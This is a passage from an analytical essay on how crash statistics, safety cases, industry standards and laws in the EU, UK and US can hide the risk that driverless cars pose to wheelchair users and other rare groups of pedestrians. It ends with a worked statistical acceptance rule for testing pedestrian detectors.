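Kraemer and Benton's 528 deaths over seven years come to about 75 a year. Americans drive roughly 3 trillion miles a year (Waymo cites 3.2 trillion for 2022), so human drivers kill one pedestrian in a wheelchair for about every 40 billion miles:

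3 trillion miles / 75 deaths = 40 billion miles per death

At that rate, the number of deaths to expect in Waymo's record is

271.3 million / 40 billion ≈ 0.007

A record without any such deaths would therefore be almost no evidence that the cars are safe for wheelchair users. Even if the cars were a hundred times as deadly to them as human drivers are, the expected number of deaths would be only 0.7, and there would be about a 50 percent chance of none at all. By the rule of three, it would take about 120 billion miles without such a death to show that the cars are no worse than human drivers, which is more than 400 times the distance Waymo has driven.

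The national average makes this look somewhat worse than it is, because Waymo's figures come from city streets, where cars meet more pedestrians per mile than on freeways or country roads. Its human baseline of 93 pedestrian injury crashes is one per 2.9 million miles. Kraemer and Benton cite about 76,000 pedestrian injuries a year nationwide. Adjusting for unreported crashes in the same way raises that to about 112,000, or one per 27 million miles. Pedestrian injuries are about nine times as common per mile on Waymo's streets. If the same is true of wheelchair users' deaths, the expected number rises from 0.007 to about 0.06, still far too low for a clean record to show much.

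### Counting injuries instead

Injuries are more common than deaths, so they give more information per mile. Kraemer and Benton cite an earlier estimate of 31.3 pedestrian injuries a year per 100,000 wheelchair users, about 15 times the death rate. The expected number of injuries in Waymo's record is therefore about 15 × 0.06, or roughly one.

With one injury expected at the human rate, a record of none would rule out, at 95 percent confidence, a rate more than about three times as high. That is weak evidence, but much stronger than the evidence from deaths. Three times the mileage with no injuries would show that the cars are no worse than human drivers. The estimate of one expected injury is rough because it combines emergency-room data with police data and assumes that wheelchair users make up the same share of injured pedestrians in Waymo's cities as in the country as a whole.

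Waymo's breakdown doesn't show whether any of the seven pedestrian crashes involved a wheelchair user. If all seven did, the cars would be injuring wheelchair users about seven times as often as human drivers do, yet the overall reduction in pedestrian injury crashes would still be 93 percent. This is very unlikely, but it is consistent with the average. Waymo publishes the report number for each crash, so anyone can look up the seven cases, but the reports might omit a wheelchair, as police reports often do.

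### Near misses and encounters

Near misses are even more common. If there were 100 for every injury, Waymo's record at the human rate would include about 100 near misses with wheelchair users, enough to notice if the true rate were twice as high.

Near misses are harder to use than to count, however. Police don't record those involving human drivers, so there is no ready baseline. People also disagree about what counts as a near miss. *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a two-year-old girl who fell while crossing a San Francisco street with her father in August 2026. He said that a Waymo car nearly ran her over and stopped within 13 feet of her, while the company said the car wouldn't have hit her. Waymo's crash figures also leave out any case in which nothing touched its car, so they wouldn't include a pedestrian who fell while jumping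 out of the way.

A car's own log of near misses may omit the most dangerous failures. If the software never detects a wheelchair user, it may not record that the car nearly hit one. To find these failures, people would have to review the raw camera footage without relying on the detector.

That footage could also provide a better measure than near misses. Suppose a car passes one wheelchair user every 1,000 miles, an invented figure. Over 271.3 million miles, the cars would have had about 271,000 such encounters. If reviewers checked a random 3,000 and found that the software had detected the person in time in all of them, the upper bound on its miss rate would be 0.1 percent. This bound assumes the encounters are independent, and most would probably be easy ones, in daylight and at low speed. But a driverless car company could still learn far more from such a sample than from waiting for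 deaths.

### Crashes with different causes

Even a reliable count of crashes doesn't show how often a car fails to detect someone. The Machine Record's *A car fleeing a California Highway Patrol pursuit ran a red light* describes a November 2023 crash in San Francisco. The fleeing car hit a Waymo that had entered the junction on a green light, then hit two pedestrians on the pavement. Waymo's report to the regulator lists the highest injury severity as "serious", although the Waymo didn't hit the pedestrians.

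In another case, a Waymo car struck a child outside a primary school in Santa Monica, and federal officials opened an investigation, as KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports. An injury count includes this crash, but as on a test track, the collision alone doesn't show which step failed. Identifying that step requires the car's sensor data and a record of what the software did with them.

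### The death of Elaine Herzberg

Investigators had such records after an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crosswalk. A safety driver was sitting behind the wheel, but the software was in control. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its report on the crash in 2019. It reconstructed how the software had classified her:

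| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9–2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other object | Stationary, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
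| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors first detected her when the car was about 110 metres away, travelling at 44 mph. Hard braking on a dry road would have stopped it in roughly 22 metres. But the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions when predicting where she would go, so it repeatedly failed to predict her steady path across the road. Uber's designers also hadn't allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

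The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before hard braking to prevent needless stops caused by false alarms, so the car began to slow only 0.2 seconds before it hit her. The investigators found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road while she looked at her phone. They also blamed Uber's poor safety management.

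A crash database counts this as one pedestrian death. The result of a detector test would depend on the scoring rule. If any box around her counted as a hit, the detector found her more than five seconds before the crash, but if the box also needed the label "pedestrian", the detector missed her every time. Neither score would show the discarded positions or the one-second delay, and adding pictures of people with bicycles to the training data wouldn't have removed the delay.

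The same failure could endanger wheelchair users. A detector trained mostly on people who walk might switch between labelling a wheelchair user "pedestrian", "bicycle" and "other object". If the prediction software ignores the object's earlier positions after each change, as Uber's did, it could fail to predict the person's path even though the sensors detected something in every frame.

### Cruise and children

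The second case comes from internal safety documents rather than a crash. In November 2023, Sam Biddle reported in The Intercept that staff at Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, were concerned about how its cars behaved around children. The documents included a warning that the cars might not take extra care near them. The company also lacked data on situations such as a child suddenly running away from an adult, falling over or wearing a costume.

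According to the documents, Cruise couldn't rule out, based on simulations, that a driverless car would have hit a child in one situation. In another test, a car detected a toddler-sized dummy but still struck it with its side mirror at 28 mph. Cruise replied that it gave children the highest safety priority, but that no vehicle, with or without a human driver, could have zero risk of a collision. It also said its driverless cars performed better than a typical human ride-hailing driver.

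The company's reply about average performance doesn't answer the concern about children, because both claims can be true. The documents show that the company had too little evidence to know whether its cars were worse than human drivers around children, a gap that its overall crash rate wouldn't have revealed.

### Failures to detect and failures to respond

The toddler-sized dummy is a clear example of a failure to respond, because the car had detected it. The software in Tempe detected an object but misclassified it and mispredicted its path. In a failure to detect, the car never registers the person. More training images may help with failures to detect, while the others may need changes to how the car predicts movement, how much room it leaves or when it brakes.

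Some failures to respond cause no collision. The delivery robot in Pittsburgh blocked a wheelchair user's way off the road but never touched her, so a count of injuries would have left her out. A car that stops across a kerb ramp could block a wheelchair user in the same way.

A car can also respond wrongly after a collision. On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which also hit her. The taxi tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise said that the taxi had misclassified the impact, according to CarExpert's *Waymo in hot water after driverless taxi hits cyclist*. Braking earlier might have reduced the taxi's impact, but to avoid dragging her, the car had to recognise that someone was underneath it.

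The companies write the crash reports themselves and can leave out details like these. GovTech reports that California suspended Cruise largely because the company withheld video from state investigators.

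## How averages enter safety cases, standards and law

Before a driverless car goes into service, its developer has to convince somebody, such as a regulator or the company's own safety board, that the car is safe enough. Engineers call the written argument a safety case. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, trace the usual definition to a British defence standard, which describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

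A safety case for the hypothetical detector with 99.99 percent accuracy might look like this:

- Claim: the car injures fewer pedestrians than human drivers do.
- Argument: the car stops for every pedestrian it detects in time, and it detects 99.99 percent of them.
- Evidence: in a test with a million pedestrians, the detector missed 100.

Turning the miss rate into injuries takes two more numbers, both invented here. Suppose a pedestrian enters the car's path once every 1,000 miles, and half of all misses cause an injury. The injury rate is then

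1/1,000 × 0.0001 × 0.5 = 1 injury per 20 million miles

Human drivers injure a pedestrian about once every 2.9 million miles on the streets where Waymo operates, so its cars seem about seven times as safe.

That conclusion assumes that the people on the street resemble the people in the test. In a town where 1 percent of pedestrians use wheelchairs, the detector would miss every wheelchair user. Although all the numbers in the evidence would still be correct, the car would injure someone about every 200,000 miles, more than 14 times as often as human drivers do.

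A crash figure enters a safety case more directly, because it compares the harm done by automated and human-driven cars without assumptions about the detector. But it is available only after the cars have driven a long way, and it gives rare groups very little weight.

### Positive risk balance

Positive risk balance is the criterion that an automated vehicle should cause less harm in total than human drivers do. Divide everyone on the road into k groups. Write A for the deaths that automated vehicles would cause in each group over some distance, and H for the deaths that human drivers would cause. The criterion is then

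A₁ + A₂ + … + Aₖ < H₁ + H₂ + … + Hₖ

A German government ethics commission included the risk balance in its 2017 report on automated driving, along with other limits such as a ban on choosing victims by their personal characteristics. Koopman and Widen complain that the industry usually cites only the risk balance.

The main argument for judging automated cars by total deaths is that delaying their launch also leads to deaths. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a model that Nidhi Kalra and David Groves built for their report *The Enemy of Good*. They used it to compare early and late launches in the United States across 500 scenarios. The table shows one comparison.

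| | Early launch | Late launch |
|---|---|---|
| Launch year | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch | 10% safer than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Time until automated cars drive 80% of miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In this example, waiting for nearly perfect cars leads to about 520,000 more deaths. The early launch saved more lives in the long run in all 500 scenarios, and in most it also saved more in the short run. One reason is the model's assumption that cars improve faster when they drive more.

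Launch didn't happen on that schedule, but the argument doesn't depend on the dates. It does depend on the length of the delay, and testing a detector on wheelchair users shouldn't take 20 years. The cost of a one-year delay depends on whether adoption later catches up:

- If adoption stays a year behind throughout, the delay costs roughly one year of savings at full scale. With about 37,000 US road deaths a year, as in 2016, that is 0.8 × 0.9 × 37,000, or about 27,000 lives. (Automated cars drive 80 percent of miles and are 90 percent safer.)
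- If adoption catches up quickly, the delay costs little more than the first year's savings. If automated cars would have driven 1 percent of miles that year and been 10 percent safer, that is 0.01 × 0.1 × 37,000, or 37 lives.

A developer that tests on wheelchair users while it is still building the car may not need to delay the launch at all.

More driving may also do little to fix this kind of failure, because a car's logs may not show the people it never detected.

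Kalra herself doesn't conclude that companies should launch as soon as their cars beat the average driver. She warns that a public backlash after a crash could halt the industry and cost the most lives of all, and she thinks the right time is probably somewhere between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". (RAND discloses that her spouse was president of a driverless vehicle company, and states that he had no influence on the work.)

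### Safety as a set of constraints

Koopman and Widen argue that a positive risk balance isn't enough. They imagine automated vehicles that halve total road deaths but double pedestrian deaths. The table illustrates this scenario with invented numbers.

| Deaths | Human drivers | Automated vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 180 | 360 |
| Everyone else | 820 | 140 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 |

This can happen only if pedestrians make up at most a quarter of the original deaths, because doubling a larger share would put pedestrian deaths alone above half the original total. Deaths in a smaller group can rise by a much larger factor while the total still falls by about half. Kraemer and Benton estimate that human drivers kill about 75 pedestrians in wheelchairs a year in the United States. If automated vehicles killed ten times as many and halved all other road deaths, the total would still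 fall by 48 percent.

Koopman and Widen propose treating safety as a set of constraints that a vehicle has to meet. Each constraint is a limit that stakeholders place on risk or some other aspect of the system. Positive risk balance can be one constraint. Others could limit a particular risk, prohibit a pattern of harm to one group, or require the car to obey the law. For example, a car that rolled slowly through stop signs might have fewer rear-end collisions, but it would be breaking the law and might hit a pedestrian it hadn't detected.

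The risk from driverless taxis may fall unevenly across San Francisco. Of 74 incidents in which the city's fire department reported problems with them, 11 happened around the Tenderloin, a small, poor district. This is weak evidence of unfair treatment, because the district is one of the busiest for emergency calls, so a taxi there is more likely to get in the way of a fire engine.

The pedestrian hypothetical shows that the total can hide a serious harm, but it doesn't settle whether the harm is acceptable. Koopman and Widen say such an outcome would be "problematic for some stakeholders", which is a prediction about people's reactions. Banning the vehicles in the table would save 180 pedestrians but lead to 680 other deaths, so someone who cares only about the number of deaths should allow the vehicles. The proposed definitions also don't specify whose constraints count or what to do if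 two conflict.

But banning a car and accepting it as it is are rarely the only options. Developers can also retrain the detector, make the car slow down near anything it can't classify, or keep it off certain streets until it improves. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* (2026), an essay that supports automated driving, takes the harm of delay seriously but argues that, if that harm were reason enough to launch, it would justify launching any system that beat the average driver, however badly that system performed around children. A more careful system would also replace drunk and distracted drivers, but only once it exists.

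### Who consents to the risk

Passengers in a driverless taxi choose to ride in it and benefit from the trip, while pedestrians share the road with it whether they want to or not. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) shows how reducing total risk can shift risk between people who haven't agreed to it. A car driving between a large truck and a small car might move towards the small car, because hitting it would do less damage than hitting the truck. Over millions of miles, truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes than drivers of small cars. Goodall thinks this may be legal but seems unfair.

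Lack of consent isn't enough to rule out automated vehicles, because nobody asks pedestrians for consent to drunk drivers either. It gives people a stronger complaint if the change makes them worse off. One way to respect that complaint is to require that no group face more harm than human drivers now cause it:

A ≤ H for every group

If this holds for every group, and at least one group is better off, the vehicles also have a positive risk balance. Anyone applying the rule must still decide which harms to count. Automated vehicles could make wheelchair users safer as passengers but less safe as pedestrians, and counting both together could again hide the added risk to them as pedestrians.

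### Whether anyone can check a limit for a rare group

For a group as small as wheelchair users, nobody can check a limit on deaths before launch, because that could take about 120 billion miles of driving. A limit on the miss rate is much easier to check, but it protects people only if the car also responds correctly to the people it detects.

Even limits on miss rates can't cover every group, because any group, such as wheelchair users, can be divided into smaller ones with no natural stopping point. Limits can protect only the groups that somebody has named. Other people depend on the developer to notice and fix failures after launch, so a safety case needs a procedure for this as well as test results.

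### What the industry standards require

Three industry standards guide most safety cases for automated vehicles. Koopman and Widen summarise their core definitions.

ISO 26262 covers harm from malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a software fault. Engineers list the hazards and rate each for severity, how often the car will be exposed to the situation, and how easily someone could control the car. They then reduce each risk until it is no longer unreasonable. The standard doesn't explicitly require them to add up the risks. A situation with a lower exposure rating may require less protection, which can disadvantage rare groups. For example, an engineer who treats "wheelchair user crossing" as a separate situation may give it a lower exposure rating than "pedestrian crossing".

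ISO 21448 covers dangerous behaviour caused by gaps in a system's specification or limits in its performance, rather than by faults. A circumstance that exposes such a gap or limit is called a "triggering condition". Koopman and Widen give the example of a car that doesn't recognise a road worker in yellow as a person because its training data contained too few people in yellow clothes. A detector that misses wheelchair users because it was trained on too few of them has the same problem.

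UL 4600 is specific to autonomous vehicles and covers the risk of the whole vehicle. It lets the developer define acceptable risk in the safety case and lists many unusual conditions to consider. It also requires developers to keep monitoring safety after launch.

| Standard | What the developer must show | How it applies to a detector that misses wheelchair users |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | No unreasonable risk from malfunctions | Poorly, if every part works as designed |
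| ISO 21448 | No unreasonable risk from gaps in the specification or limits of performance | Well, once someone identifies wheelchair users as a triggering condition |
| UL 4600 | Acceptable overall risk, as the safety case defines it | Depends on the limits the developer sets |

These core definitions define risk by the probability and severity of harm or loss, regardless of who suffers it, so none of them requires separate results for each group. The EU's AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines risk in much the same way. But the two ISO standards also define a risk as unreasonable if it is unacceptable by society's moral standards. An assessor could therefore reject a car that fails wheelchair users even if its average risk is low.

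### The EU AI Act

The AI Act has the most explicit rules about groups, but they cover only systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 10* requires training and test data to be "sufficiently representative" and, where applicable, to have suitable statistical properties for the groups on whom the system is meant to be used. Developers must also look for biases that could affect people's health or safety, and for gaps in the data that prevent compliance.

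The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the instructions that come with a system to state its accuracy and, "when appropriate", its performance for specific groups "on which the system is intended to be used". Both phrases are open to interpretation. A developer might decide that group results aren't appropriate, or that a braking system is used by drivers and not "on" the pedestrians in front of the car.

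These requirements don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by those dates generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities, such as police face recognition, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

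Most of the Act doesn't apply directly to cars. EU vehicle approval law is listed in Section B of Annex I, and high-risk AI in products covered by that section is exempt from nearly all the Act's provisions, including Articles 10 and 13. Instead, the European Commission's *Article 109* requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes certain vehicle safety rules for AI components. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 107 Amendment to Regulation (EU) 2018/858* reproduces a similar clause for vehicle approval. Both clauses have applied since 27 July 2026. They could lead to a rule requiring carmakers to report how well their cars detect wheelchair users, but they don't guarantee one.

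The Digital Omnibus also adds Article 4a, which lets developers use sensitive personal data to find and correct bias if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't work. This includes health data, so the article could make it easier to test how systems perform on disabled people. Developers must restrict access to the data and delete them afterwards. But Article 4a isn't among the few provisions that apply to high-risk systems in cars, so on a literal reading carmakers can't rely on it.

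### British and American rules

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act became law on 20 May 2024, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). It requires the government to write safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for their use to make British roads safer overall.

The government's consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026), contains ten draft principles. The sixth says automated vehicles should improve road safety "for all", which includes avoiding "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The seventh requires them to interact safely with all road users and mentions children, older adults and disabled people. These two principles come close to Koopman and Widen's idea of constraints, but the draft doesn't define "disproportionate", so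 someone could argue that a 10 percent increase in risk for wheelchair users is proportionate if everyone else's risk falls by half.

The draft sets no numerical target, not even an overall one. The government says early fleets will be too small to give statistically significant results, and crash figures will arrive too late to help it decide whether to authorise a vehicle. Assessors will instead look at behaviour, such as how a car anticipates hazards. Comparisons with human drivers must use data that represent sober, attentive British drivers and comparable places and circumstances, but the draft does not require the data to represent the mix of pedestrians.

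Whether a self-driving car is judged to have done better than a human in a crash can depend on which human driver it is compared with. After a Waymo car hit a child outside a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, the company argued that a human driver would have hit the child at a higher speed. According to Changing Lanes, Koopman thinks a careful driver would have slowed down near the school before any child ran out.

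The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026) reports that the minister expects the full regulatory framework by late 2027. A planned United Nations regulation would also require manufacturers to submit a safety case and show that their systems are at least as safe as a competent and careful driver. In June 2026 the British government expected the regulation to come into force in early 2027 if countries adopted it.

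Koopman and Widen describe two main parts of U.S. federal vehicle safety regulation. Cars must meet specific standards, which will include Standard 127 on emergency braking once it takes effect. NHTSA can also investigate safety defects and require recalls. Neither part requires companies to report how well their cars detect each group.

NHTSA's authority over vehicle defects could still protect a small group, because the agency hasn't historically weighed a defect against a vehicle's overall benefit. A car that kept hitting wheelchair users could still be found defective even if it performed well on average. But investigators usually need a pattern of crashes. In one investigation of a driver assistance system that hit emergency vehicles, the pattern involved at least 14 crashes, 15 injuries and one death. A pattern among wheelchair users could take much longer to notice, especially when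 police reports don't mention the wheelchair.

### A worked acceptance rule

A regulator could combine a limit on the average with limits for separate groups. The numbers below use the earlier safety case's assumptions that a pedestrian enters the car's path every 1,000 miles and that half of all misses cause an injury. Human drivers who injure one pedestrian every 2.9 million miles injure about 1 in 2,900 of those who enter their path. An automated car would match them with a miss rate of about 2 in 2,900, or 0.069 percent. For simplicity, suppose this matching miss rate is the same for every group.

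The rule has four parts:

1. Overall limit: the 95 percent upper bound on the miss rate for all pedestrians is at most 0.02 percent.
2. Group limit: the upper bound for each named group is at most 0.06 percent. The regulator names the groups before the test, after consulting disabled people and others at risk. The list might include wheelchair users, cane users, children and people in reflective clothing.
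3. Minimum test size: each named group has at least 5,000 independent encounters.
4. Groups found later: the developer reviews complaints and random raw footage for possible failing groups. It then tests each suspected group on at least 20 new encounters. If the detector misses anyone, the developer restricts the car's use until it has fixed the problem and the group has passed parts 2 and 3.

The detector must use the same confidence threshold throughout, with a limit on false alarms. Otherwise a car could pass by braking for everything.

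If a detector misses no one in 5,000 encounters, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its miss rate is 3/5,000, or 0.06 percent. But even a good detector with a true miss rate of 0.01 percent has a 39 percent chance of missing someone in 5,000 encounters. Tested on ten named groups, it would almost certainly miss someone in at least one. The developer could instead commit in advance to testing 20,000 encounters per group and allowing at most six misses in each. The good detector would then have about a 96 percent chance of passing for all ten groups. A detector whose true miss rate exceeded 0.06 percent for any group would still have less than a 5 percent chance of passing.

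Part 4 needs only 20 encounters because it is meant to detect large failures. If a group's true miss rate were 0.06 percent, the chance of at least one miss in 20 encounters would be 1.2 percent. One miss is therefore enough to justify restricting the car, provided the 20 encounters don't include the case that raised the suspicion.

The test would be expensive. At the assumed rates, a car would have to drive about 500 million miles for 5,000 wheelchair users to enter its path by chance. Testers would have to stage most encounters or take them from footage of people the car merely passed, and filming one volunteer 5,000 times wouldn't count. The limits also depend on the invented numbers. If pedestrians entered the car's path every 100 miles, matching human drivers would require a miss rate of about 0.007 percent, and each group would need about 43,000 encounters without a miss.

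The table applies the rule to the hypothetical detector.

| Part of the rule | Result | Passes? |
|---|---|---|
| Overall limit of 0.02% | 100 misses among 1,000,000 pedestrians, upper bound 0.012% | Yes |
| Group limit of 0.06% | 80 misses among 80 wheelchair users, lower bound 96.3% | No |
| At least 5,000 encounters per group | 80 wheelchair users | No |
| Plan for groups found later | Depends on the developer's procedures | Unknown |

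The minimum test size matters most if a benchmark leaves out wheelchair users, as nuScenes does. The detector would then have 20 misses among 999,920 people and no recorded misses among wheelchair users. It would easily pass the overall limit, and a developer could claim that no result broke the group limit. The detector would still fail because the test lacked the required 5,000 encounters with wheelchair users.
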